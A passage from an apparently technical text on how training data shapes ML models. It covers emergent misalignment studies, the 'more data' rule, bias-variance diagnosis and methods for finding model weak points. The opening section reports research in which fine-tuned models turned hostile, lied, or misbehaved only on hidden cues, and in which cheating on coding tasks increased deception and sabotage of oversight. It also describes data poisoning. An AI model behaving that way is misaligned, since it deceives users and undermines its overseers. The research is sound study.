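Training can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the examples. Large language models are first pre-trained on enormous amounts of text, then fine-tuned on smaller sets of example conversations. In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on requests for help with Python programming, paired with answers that contained insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised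 in code.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls from the original study. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second control is more informative because the answers still contained insecure code, yet the model did not turn hostile. The original examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "harm the person who asks". Supplying insecure code to a user who wants it for a lesson doesn't fit the broad rule. In machine teaching terms, the educational request helps rule out an alternative that the original examples had left in the class.

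Insecure code is one of several kinds of training data that can cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, reproduced the insecure-code result with the original 6,000 coding requests and then generated wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Each field had about 6,000 questions, with separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wrong advice in any of the fields caused broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi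 scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading through the data.

The result has limits. The wrong advice was synthetic, and each training set contained only wrong answers. When the OpenAI team used human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Training on real coding tasks in which the model could cheat led to more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment.

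Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on just 200 harmless examples, and the misalignment disappeared from their tests. Dubiński and colleagues later found that adding harmless data can leave the misalignment in place for certain inputs. They first mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions less than 0.4% of the time. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the conversation look more like the training examples. With only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, as were 31.2% of the newer GPT-4.1's. When they trained on insecure code first and harmless conversations afterwards, even after 10,000 harmless examples models could still misbehave on prompts that hinted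 at code.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained poison, while the rest were safe and had no fish. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. An engineer would find this weak point only by testing the slice of inputs about fishing trips.

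The educational control needs the same qualification. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the educational data, showed significant misalignment when the test question contained cues from the training requests, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. So the stated purpose prevented misalignment in ordinary conversations, but not whenever such cues were present. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, in which developers add to the training prompts an explicit request for behaviour they don't want, such as writing code that passes only the given tests. The model is then less likely to show that behaviour when nobody requests it. In Dubiński and colleagues' tests, the added request could later trigger misalignment, and so could a similarly worded instruction with the opposite meaning. Using training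 answers from the model itself reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports some success in predicting how far the effects of a set of examples will spread. The study measured how close each test question lay to the centre of the training data in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness across 12 combinations of model and data set. This fits the results with fishing trips and Python strings. Engineers can measure the distance before training, but it only ranks questions by risk and does not predict what the model will answer.

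Predicting the effect of individual examples looks harder. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compared different 5% portions of a harmful data set. One portion led to misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, and another only 20%. The most influential examples also differed between model families and sizes, so a portion chosen for one model may not work the same way in another. Zhu and colleagues' straight line similarly did not carry over when λ changed.

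Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. Wang and colleagues looked for internal features, or patterns of activity, that became stronger after fine-tuning, and found one that corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text connected with such features in four other models and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, a few thousand coding examples can have such a broad effect because they activate a character that the model had already learned from its pre-training text. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* disputes this, arguing that the effect is fundamentally different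 from a change of persona and that no general direction of misalignment carries over between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) considers the question open because each explanation rests on a different combination of data, models and training methods.

If the persona account is right, the 6,000 examples were only a small part of the specification. Most of it was in pre-training text that the people doing the fine-tuning had neither chosen nor read. Even if the account is wrong, the results of fine-tuning depend on the starting model, so engineers can't work out the effect of a data set by studying that data set alone.

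Because a model depends on its data, anyone who can add to the training data can alter the specification. Zhu and colleagues treat data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training examples, as machine teaching with a hostile teacher. For example, an attacker who knows how a spam filter updates itself can send it emails that shift its threshold until certain spam gets through.

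## The rule that a gap between training and test error calls for more data

A common rule tells engineers to add training data when training error is low and test error is high. Kuwajima and colleagues object that the rule does not show which data to add. They take it from a talk that Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave at NVIDIA's GPU Technology Conference in 2015. insideHPC (2015) introduced the talk by claiming that deep learning systems (large neural networks) "scale well by absorbing huge amounts of data". In an interview with Fortune (2015) later that year, Ng compared powerful computers to a rocket's engine and data to its fuel, and said that a rocket needs plenty of both.

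The rule is older than the talk. Muller (2018), in *Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides for an MIT course, describes it as part of the approach that neural network researchers at Bell Labs developed between 1985 and 1995, largely under the influence of the learning theorist Vladimir Vapnik. If test error was far above training error, they collected more examples or reduced the model's capacity (its ability to fit many different patterns, which usually grows with the number of parameters). If the two errors were about equal, they increased the capacity.

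### Bias and variance

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a draft handbook for development teams, Ng (2018) explains the reasoning with a program that recognises cats in photographs, a task on which people make almost no mistakes. He measures the program's error on a development set (also called validation data), which here serves the same purpose as test data.

| Training error | Development error | Ng's diagnosis | Main remedy |
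|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | High variance | More training data |
| 15% | 16% | High bias | A larger model |
| 15% | 30% | High bias and high variance | Both |
| 0.5% | 1% | Neither | None needed |

Ng informally uses "bias" to mean the training error and "variance" to mean the error gap, which is the development error minus the training error. In statistics, variance describes how much a model changes when it learns from a different sample. A model trained on a few cat pictures may learn a coincidence in that sample, such as a sofa that appears in several of them. The sofa helps it on the training pictures but not on new ones, which creates an error gap. In a larger sample, such coincidences tend to cancel out.

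More pictures would not help the team with 15% training error and 16% test error reach a target of 5%. A model usually does worse on new pictures than on those it has trained on. Training error also tends to rise as the training set grows, because a model can easily memorise two pictures but not 10,000, some of them blurry or wrongly labelled. The test error is therefore unlikely to fall below 15%, which is far above the target.

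Some tasks have a limit that no model can beat. Ng gives the example of a speech recogniser for recordings of which 14% are so noisy that nobody can understand them. He then divides the error into three parts:

development error = optimal error + avoidable bias + variance.

If the optimal error is 14%, the training error is 15% and the development error is 30%, then training error is one percentage point above optimal and development error is fifteen points above training error. A larger model could remove only the one point, while more recordings could remove up to fifteen. Ng would estimate the optimal error by measuring how well the best available people do. If a typical doctor misreads 10% of a set of X-rays and a team of experienced doctors misreads 2%, the optimal error is at most 2%.

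Besides adding data, engineers can reduce variance by stopping training early, giving the model fewer kinds of input, or using regularisation, which discourages large parameter values, as the setting λ did in ridge regression. These alternatives can increase bias. Ng considers more data the simplest and most reliable remedy, if a team can get much more of it and has the computing power to use it.

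### Learning curves

One pair of error figures shows a gap but not how quickly more data would close it. Ng recommends using a learning curve to estimate this. A team with 10,000 examples trains separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and all 10,000, and plots the development error of each. If the curve is still falling steeply at 10,000, doubling the data may be enough to reach the target. If it has flattened, the team can avoid spending months collecting more data.

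The end of a curve can be hard to judge by eye, especially if the development set is small. Ng therefore plots training error on the same chart. Training error normally rises with more data while development error falls, so the future development error should lie between the two curves. If the training curve is already above the target, more data of the same kind will not be enough to reach it.

### Gaps that come from different data

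In practice, training and development data often come from different sources. Ng describes a team that has 200,000 cat pictures from websites and 10,000 pictures from users of its phone app, which tend to be blurrier and darker. The app has to work on the users' pictures, so he would keep 5,000 of these for development and testing and train on everything else. A gap between training and development error may then arise because the model learned incidental details of its training pictures, or because it handles new website pictures well but fails on users' pictures. Ng calls the second problem data mismatch.

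To tell them apart, he holds out another set, which he calls the "training dev" set. It has the same mix of website and phone pictures as the training data, but the model does not train on it.

| Training error | Error on the extra held-out set | Development error | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | High variance |
| 1% | 1.5% | 10% | Data mismatch |
| 10% | 11% | 20% | High bias and data mismatch |

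In the second row, mismatch accounts for 8.5 of the nine points between training and development error. Another 200,000 website pictures would do little to reduce those 8.5 points. Ng would first find out how the two sources differ and then look for training data that resemble the development examples on which the model fails.

Ng gives the example of a speech recogniser trained mostly on recordings from quiet rooms and used in cars. If the training data include some car recordings, the team can compare the model's error on those with its error on car recordings it has not trained on. A large difference suggests that more car recordings would help. This applies the gap rule to a single slice of the data and partly answers the objection by Kuwajima and colleagues, although Ng warns that the process comes with no guarantees.

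### The rule applied to a pedestrian detector

The detector that Kuwajima and colleagues use as an example shows what an overall gap between training and test error can hide. Suppose its training error is 1%, and the test images have the same mix of weather and time of day as the training images. The error figures below are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Share of images | Test error | Contribution to overall test error |
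|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 2% | 0.8 points |
| Fine night | 30% | 4% | 1.2 points |
| Rainy day | 20% | 5% | 1.0 point |
| Rainy night | 10% | 30% | 3.0 points |
| All | 100% | 6.0% | 6.0 points |

Training error is low and test error is six times as high, so an engineer following the rule would add data. That is sensible, but the two overall figures do not show that half of the test error comes from the tenth of the images taken on rainy nights. The detector is wrong on 30% of those images. In their own illustration, Kuwajima and colleagues require it to be right 85% of the time on rainy nights, so its error is twice what they allow.

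If the engineers collect new images in the old proportions, only one in ten will show a rainy night. They would then need 10,000 new images to double the 1,000 rainy-night images they already have, compared with 1,000 if they collected only rainy nights. Test error might still fall, giving a false impression of progress. If the new images halved the error in the other three conditions and left rainy nights at 30%, it would fall from 6.0% to 4.5%. Ng's extra held-out set would not reveal the problem with rainy nights, because it would contain the same mix as the test data. Its error would also be about 6.0%, which would correctly indicate variance but not show which condition it came from.

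Now suppose that nobody photographed rainy nights, so both the training and the test data lack them. The other three conditions contribute 3.0 points and make up 90% of driving, so the measured test error is 3.0 / 0.9, or 3.3%. The detector seems better because the test omits its hardest condition. Rainy nights still make up a tenth of real driving, so if the detector's error on them is still 30%, its error in use is still 6.0%. A detector that has never trained on such images would probably do worse. Adding more data from the same source would not fix this. Ng's extra set would reveal the problem only if the development images came from real driving. The three figures would then be 1%, 3.3% and 6.0%, with 2.7 points due to mismatch.

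In a different variant, the training set includes rainy-night images, but the detector gets 28% of them wrong even in training. These failures add 2.8 points to the overall training error, which comes to 3.7% if the error in other conditions is 1%. That may look low beside a test error of 6.0%. On rainy nights alone, the error rises only two points, from 28% in training to 30% in testing. The other conditions, which the detector already handles well, account for 2.1 points of the overall 2.3-point gap. Data that closed the gap completely would therefore still leave the detector wrong on about 28% of rainy-night images.

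A training error of 28% has other likely causes. The people labelling dark images may have guessed, the camera may not capture enough light, or the model may lack the capacity to fit these images along with the rest. Ng suggests checking whether a person can do the task from the same input. If people can see the pedestrians and the labels are right, the engineers should look at the model. Extra rainy-night images might still help a model that is too small by giving rainy nights more weight in the average loss, but its error in other conditions could rise.

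| | Training error | Measured test error | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy nights in both data sets | 1% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Rainy nights missing from both | 1% | 3.3% | 6.0% or more |
| Detector also fails on rainy nights in training | 3.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Engineers could recognise the last variant from its overall training error, because failures on 28% of a tenth of the images would make that error at least 2.8%, rather than 1%. Failures on a narrower slice would be too few to recognise this way. If pedestrians with umbrellas on rainy nights made up 1% of the training images and the detector failed on 28% of them, training error would rise by only 0.28 percentage points.

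### Networks that fit any labels

The rule applies when training error is low, but large networks can reach low training error on almost any data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, with a random one. They then trained several standard networks without changing any settings. The networks still learned the training labels perfectly or almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a network learned 95.2% of the random labels. Networks could even fit labels attached to images of random pixels.

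Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labels for n examples of d numbers each. SMIRK's images have 360,960 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so such a network would need about 1.1 million parameters to reproduce any labels for 10,000 images. SMIRK's detector has 7.5 million parameters.

The following four training runs on CIFAR-10 used no regularisation or augmentation. All four ended with zero training error, but the networks' test errors differed greatly.

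| Network and labels | Parameters | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional), true labels | 1.65 million | 0% | 14.3% |
| AlexNet (convolutional), true labels | 1.39 million | 0% | 23.9% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers, true labels | 1.74 million | 0% | 47.6% |
| Inception, random labels | 1.65 million | 0% | 90.2% |

An engineer following the rule would add data in every row. No amount of added data would help when the labels are random. With true labels, replacing the plain network with Inception cut test error by 33 percentage points without adding pictures. Training Inception on random crops of the same pictures reduced its test error further, to 10.7%.

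Zhang and colleagues also gave random labels to only some of the pictures. The networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted ones. A large gap can therefore be a sign of bad labels, even if training error is zero. Memorisation also undermines Ng's calculation for speech. If a network memorised every recording, including the 14% that nobody can understand, its training error would be zero. A development error of 30% would then all count as variance, although more data could never remove 14 points of it. Engineers could infer little from low training error except that the network is large, and the rule would amount to adding data whenever test error is high.

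Training error is more informative when the class of possible models is limited. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that classical learning theory limits the gap between training error and the true error on new data from the same source, and that the limit is tighter for classes with lower capacity. For a class of |H| rules and m random examples, a standard textbook result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no rule in the class has a gap larger than

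√[(ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m].

With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the formula limits the gap to about two percentage points for the 101 threshold rules from the teaching example. If each of the SMIRK detector's 7.5 million parameters is a 32-bit number, the same formula gives a limit of about 9,100 percentage points, which is useless because no gap can exceed 100.

Classical theory also led engineers to expect that a model with zero training error would do badly on new data. Modern networks often do well anyway, which researchers call benign interpolation. In a related pattern called double descent, test error first falls as a model grows, then rises to a peak around the size at which the model can only just fit every training example, and then falls again as the model grows further.

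Because of this second fall, a model with zero training error may still be too small. Enlarging it may reduce test error without new data, while the old Bell Labs remedy of reducing capacity could move it back towards the peak. Near the peak, adding data can increase test error, because a larger training set needs a larger model to fit it, so the peak moves to a larger model size. This is an exception to Ng's claim that more data can't hurt, though a narrow one that suitable regularisation can often remove.

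A popular explanation for benign interpolation is that training selects the simplest of the many models that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern simple classes of models, and that no theorem connects the simplicity of a single model to a small error on new data. Engineers therefore have no general way to predict from a large network's training error how much higher its test error will be, and have to measure the gap.

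### Bias, variance and noise for each group

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a more precise diagnosis. They study models that make more mistakes for some groups of people than for others, but their method also works for slices such as rainy nights. For each group a, they divide the expected error into three parts:

error(a) = noise(a) + bias(a) + variance(a).

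The terms have stricter definitions than Ng's. They are based on many models of the same kind, each trained on a different sample of data, and the majority answer those models give for each input. Bias is the difference between the majority answer and the best possible answer. Variance is how often individual models differ from the majority. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the inputs do not contain enough information. These definitions do not include training error, so a network that has memorised its training data can still have a high bias.

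Suppose ten detectors process one rainy-night picture in which a person could clearly recognise a pedestrian. If seven output "pedestrian", the majority is right, bias is 0 and variance is 0.3, which is also the share of wrong outputs. If only three output "pedestrian", the majority is wrong and bias is 1. The three outputs that differ from the majority are now right, so Chen and colleagues subtract the variance, and the error is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

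Each part has its own remedy:

| Main source of error | What it would mean on rainy nights | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Detectors trained on different samples give different answers | More rainy-night images |
| Bias | They mostly give the same wrong answer, although the picture is clear | A more flexible model |
| Noise | The picture does not show enough to decide | Another measurement, such as a thermal camera |

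The drone that landed too smoothly for its sensors to detect the landing had a noise problem in this sense. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, a model can have equal expected errors on both only if it gets additional information or does worse than the best possible model on at least one of them.

To estimate how much more data would help, they draw a separate learning curve for each group and fit it with the formula

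error(a, n) = α · n^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training examples and α, β and δ are constants for that group. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, and what remains is δ, the group's noise plus any bias that more data can't remove.

In one case study, Chen and colleagues predicted from US census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the difference between the sexes in this kind of error shrank by 40%. From fitted curves, they estimated that unlimited data would leave a difference of about four points. The model also wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of the men and 3.3% of the women who earned less. For this kind of error, they estimated that unlimited data would leave a difference of about eight points,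 roughly what it already was, so more data would hardly narrow it.

Chen and colleagues then looked for subgroups with especially large differences. Among people in managerial jobs, the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women but only 15.7% of the high-earning men. They suggest that the recorded facts may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, classifying managerial jobs more finely could help more than adding more people to the data.

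In another case study, a model predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using clinical notes from 25,879 patients. Of the five ethnic groups, Hispanic patients had the lowest error, even though they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 70.8%. A model can have low error on a rare slice, so engineers should check the error on a slice before they collect more data for it.

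The method is hard to apply in full. Engineers can estimate variance by retraining on different samples, but separating bias from noise requires assumptions about the data, particularly when the inputs consist of many numbers. Even with the census data, the methods disagreed. One estimated the noise for men at between 10% and 19% and another at between 0.1% and 4%, so at least one is wrong. All the methods gave higher upper estimates for men than for women, which makes the ranking more credible than the figures. The problem is worse for images with hundreds of thousands of pixels. The constant δ is also difficult to estimate, because the shrinking term usually dominates the curve at practical sample sizes.

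Chen and colleagues' analysis does not cover systematic errors in the labels. If the people labelling rainy-night images regularly mistook pedestrians for signposts, a detector that copied the mistake would appear unbiased. The engineers also have to know which groups to compare, and finding them is a separate task.

### When more data is the right answer

The gap rule works well if the new examples come from the conditions in which the model will be used, their labels are right, the inputs contain enough information, and the error is still falling as the training set grows. In the census example, the rate at which the model missed high earners was still falling. Chen and colleagues also predicted book ratings from reviews, with a mean squared error of 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. They estimated that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented sex might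 remove the difference completely.

Data that engineers add without a particular slice in mind may still help that slice. In preliminary experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, and errors rose for every group because each model had fewer examples and could not learn from the other groups. A detector may likewise learn something about rainy nights from fine nights and rainy days. Collecting more data in the old proportions may therefore improve a weak slice, though inefficiently.

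Before collecting more images, the engineers of the pedestrian detector could train it on a random half of their 10,000 images and compare the rainy-night error with the 30% they get from the full set. If the error with half the images is 38%, more data would probably help. If it is 31%, they should check the labels, the camera and the model. They need enough rainy-night test images to tell these cases apart. A test set of 1,000 images in the usual proportions contains only 100 rainy-night images, so a measured error of 30% is compatible with a true error from about 21% to 39%. With 1,000 rainy-night test images, the range would narrow to about 27% to 33%.

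## Finding a model's weak points

Engineers can compare the error on rainy nights with the error on fine days only if they already suspect that rain and darkness matter. Usually nobody knows in advance which slices a model handles badly, so engineers have to search for its weak points. A weak point is a slice on which the model fails clearly more often than it does overall, or more often than its requirement allows. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) expresses the comparison with overall performance as

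average loss on the slice > average loss on all inputs + ε,

where ε is a margin that engineers choose. The paper adds that the inputs in a slice should be as coherent as possible, so that people can tell what they have in common. Without this condition, the collection of all misclassified images would be the perfect weak point, with an error of 100%, but it would not tell engineers which images to collect.

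### Errors, rare cases and adversarial examples

An error such as a missed pedestrian indicates a weak point only if the model also fails on similar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues found that equally accurate versions of a model can disagree even on ordinary pictures, so retraining with another random seed will remove some single errors and introduce new ones.

The intensive-care study by Chen and colleagues showed that rare cases are not necessarily a model's weak points. A model can also do badly on a common condition.

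An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest measuring resistance to such changes by the largest distance from a given image within which the model still answers correctly, which covers only inputs close to that one image. An attacker can start from a clear photograph of a kind that the detector normally gets right, so an adversarial example does not show which kind of road scene is missing from the data. Developers still sometimes have people write adversarial examples for training.

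*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) surveys published failures and identifies three common causes of weak points. The affected group of examples may be rare in the training data, like one type of hip fracture in a hospital's X-rays. Its labels may be unusually unreliable. Or the model may rely on something that usually accompanies the right answer. For example, models that detect collapsed lungs have learned to look for the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they miss collapsed lungs in patients who don't have a drain yet, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

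### Reading and counting errors

The simplest way to find weak points requires only labelled images and someone to look at the mistakes. In his handbook, Ng recommends taking about 100 development examples that the model got wrong and noting in a spreadsheet what each one shows. If five of the 100 are dogs mistaken for cats, eliminating that mistake would lower a 10% error rate only to 9.5%. If 50 are, it could lower the rate to 5%.

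A count of errors does not show how often the model fails on a category. For that, engineers also need the category's share of all images:

error on the slice / overall error = share of the errors / share of all images.

In the pedestrian example, rainy nights account for half of the errors but only a tenth of the images. Their share of the errors is five times their share of the images, which matches an error rate of 30% against 6% overall. The model does no worse than average on a category with 40% of the errors and 40% of the images, even though that category may be the largest in the spreadsheet.

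Heat maps can help people inspect errors by marking the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. Kuwajima and colleagues point out that if the marked area is sensible and the answer still seems wrong, the label may be the mistake. But Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that inspecting errors this way is slow and prone to confirmation bias.

Language models can now do some of the reading of failed answers. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, used Claude Opus 5 to assign a main cause to each of 8,573 failed answers from 24 models. Claude attributed 94% of the failures to the model misreading something in the scene or missing something the scene implied, rather than reasoning badly from the right facts. When five or more models failed the same task, Claude typically assigned the same cause to 80% of them. These figures depend on the judgement of one model,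 which had to infer each cause from the question, the reference answer and the failed answer.

### Measuring error over named conditions

If engineers know which conditions might matter and have test images tagged with those conditions, a program can calculate the error for each one. The conditions can come from a catalogue such as CV-HAZOP, which adapts to computer vision a method from the chemical industry. In the original method, a team goes through the parts of a plant and considers what would happen if there were more, less or none of something. For a camera, "more light" might lead the team to consider glare from a low sun. According to Kuwajima and colleagues, the catalogue held 1,469 manually entered risks by 2019, and developers could use it to check what their test data cover. They could also give more weight to the risks with the worst consequences. For instance, missing a pedestrian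 may matter most on a city street by day, while missing a vehicle may matter most on a highway at night.

The number of possible combinations of conditions also grows quickly. Ten conditions with four possible values each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. One response is k-projection coverage, which requires the data to include every combination of values for every set of k conditions, but not every combination of all the conditions. The six lists that Dmitriev and colleagues wrote for airport signs allow 1,296 full combinations but only 166 pairs of values (k = 2). Each image includes 15 pairs, and 25 well-chosen images are enough to include all 166.

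Twenty-five images are far too few to measure an error rate for each pair, so coverage shows only that a situation is present in the data. A data set that covers every pair may still lack a combination of three, such as rain, darkness and an umbrella.

In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) combine coverage with a search for failures. They add test images for missing combinations, except those that would hardly ever occur, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow. If the model does worse on the enlarged test set, they take that as a sign that the new images are useful. Measured performance fell in case studies on stop signs and railway tracks. But engineers also need to keep a representative test set, because one filled with failures can't be used to estimate how often the model will fail in use.

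Many data sets lack the necessary tags. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 19% reported on age groups and fewer than 4% on race or ethnicity. *HiBug2* (2025) uses a GPT model to propose attributes and tag the data, then searches for combinations of attributes with high error. The paper argues that a few wrong tags hardly change a slice's average. This is reasonable if the wrong tags are random, but a tagging model that often fails on dark images could hide the tested model's own weakness on those images.

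### Writing tests of expected behaviour

Engineers who have no tags may still know how the model should behave in particular situations. CheckList, a method for language software that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, turns such knowledge into tests. The tester first lists abilities that the model should have, such as understanding negation, and then writes up to three types of test for each:

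| Type of test | Example for a model that rates the mood of hotel reviews |
|---|---|
| Simple cases with a known answer | "The room was not clean" should be negative. |
| Changes that should not affect the answer | Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" should leave the rating the same. |
| Changes with a known direction | Adding "The staff were rude" should not make the rating more positive. |

The tester can quickly produce hundreds of cases by writing a sentence with gaps and letting a program fill them from word lists. The share of failed cases shows how well the model performs on that ability. The last two types of test don't need a correct label for the original sentence. They resemble the invariances that Salay and Czarnecki want in a written specification.

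People can only write tests for problems they think of. AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg published in 2022, uses a language model to suggest more. A person starts with a few tests, the language model writes similar ones, and a program runs them on the model being tested. The person keeps the valid tests, sorts them into topics, and gives the language model the ones that model failed or nearly failed as examples for the next round. Each round therefore tends to get closer to a weak point. The person still has to decide the right answers, and the failure rate on invented sentences does not show how often real users write anything similar.

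*GH-ESD* (2025) applies a related idea to systems that locate objects in images. A language model generates hypotheses about where the system fails, a vision-language model (which processes images and text) finds matching cases, and a statistical check compares the hypotheses with the actual errors.

### Grouping errors by algorithm

Slice discovery methods look for groups of similar inputs on which the model often fails, without anyone having to name the conditions for failure first. People then work out what each group has in common. The search needs data the model has not trained on, because a large network may make almost no errors on its training data.

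Domino, the method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, has three steps. In the first, another model converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. For ordinary photographs, they use CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts to give matching images and texts similar embeddings. Two pictures of wet streets at night should therefore have embeddings close to each other and to that of the phrase "a wet street at night".

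In the second step, Domino sorts the images into groups. It assumes that each image i, with embedding zᵢ, correct label yᵢ and model output ŷᵢ, comes from one of several groups j, and it adjusts the groups to make the observed data as probable as possible. The probability score for one image is

Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ.

The setting γ controls how much weight the grouping gives to errors relative to appearance. At γ = 0 the groups depend only on what the images look like, so rainy-night images might form a group whether or not the detector gets them right. A very large γ would put all missed pedestrians together, regardless of appearance. At values in between, Domino can form a group of similar-looking images in which the detector misses the pedestrian. It returns the groups where labels and outputs differ most.

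In the third step, Domino names each group. It averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average for the most common class in the group. If that class is pedestrians, this removes what all pedestrians share. Domino then picks the phrase, such as "rain" or "darkness", whose embedding best matches the remainder.

To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted weak points by making a subgroup rare, linking the label to an irrelevant feature or corrupting some labels. They kept a case only if the trained model was at least ten percentage points less accurate on the affected slice. Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked description was the slice's correct name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases,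 depending on the cause of the weak point.

Domino missed almost two thirds of the planted slices, but it may sometimes have found a real weak point that nobody had planted. The researchers also tried grouping the images by correct label and model output, which puts all missed pedestrians, for example, in one group. This baseline beat Domino's grouping method when the model relied on an irrelevant feature. A likely reason is that if a model relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, nearly all the collapsed lungs it misses will be in patients without a drain, so the misses already form a coherent group.

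### What people conclude from the groups

A group of images is useful to engineers only if they draw the right conclusion from it. If they wrongly decide that a detector fails in snow, they may waste time collecting photographs of snow. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this step with 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. They trained an image model on everyday photographs and ran Domino and another method, PlaneSpot, on images of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a baseline, they used random collections of images in which the model had missed the object.

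Each student saw 12 groups from the three sources, without knowing which source a group came from. For each group, the student looked at 20 images and described where the model seemed to fail. Three students described each of the 60 groups, which gave 180 hypotheses. To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find other images that might fit the description, confirmed up to 40 of them by eye and measured the model's accuracy on those. They counted the hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

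| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Standard error | Images fitting the student's description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Domino helped these students, but more than a quarter of the conclusions they drew with it were wrong. Reading random errors, which requires no special software, led to a correct conclusion about a third of the time.

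Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when most images in the group fitted the student's description. They were correct 60% of the time when at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms favour images with errors and may therefore pick out the failures from a category that the model mostly handles well. For example, a detector might find hundreds of giraffes standing behind trees and miss 20, and a group made up of those 20 would look like a weak point.

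The three students also often disagreed about how to describe the algorithms' groups. They gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups, such as one showing broccoli on pizza, and three different descriptions for 30%.

The study was small, and the students were not experts on the images, as a radiologist would be for X-rays. CLIP's choice of images could also affect the check. The model recognised 88% of the broccoli in the images CLIP ranked highest, but 58% of all the broccoli. The researchers allowed for this by comparing samples CLIP selected in the same way, and their main findings held when they varied the procedure. Because Domino also uses CLIP to form its groups, the check might still have favoured it slightly over PlaneSpot, which uses the tested model's own embeddings.

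### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

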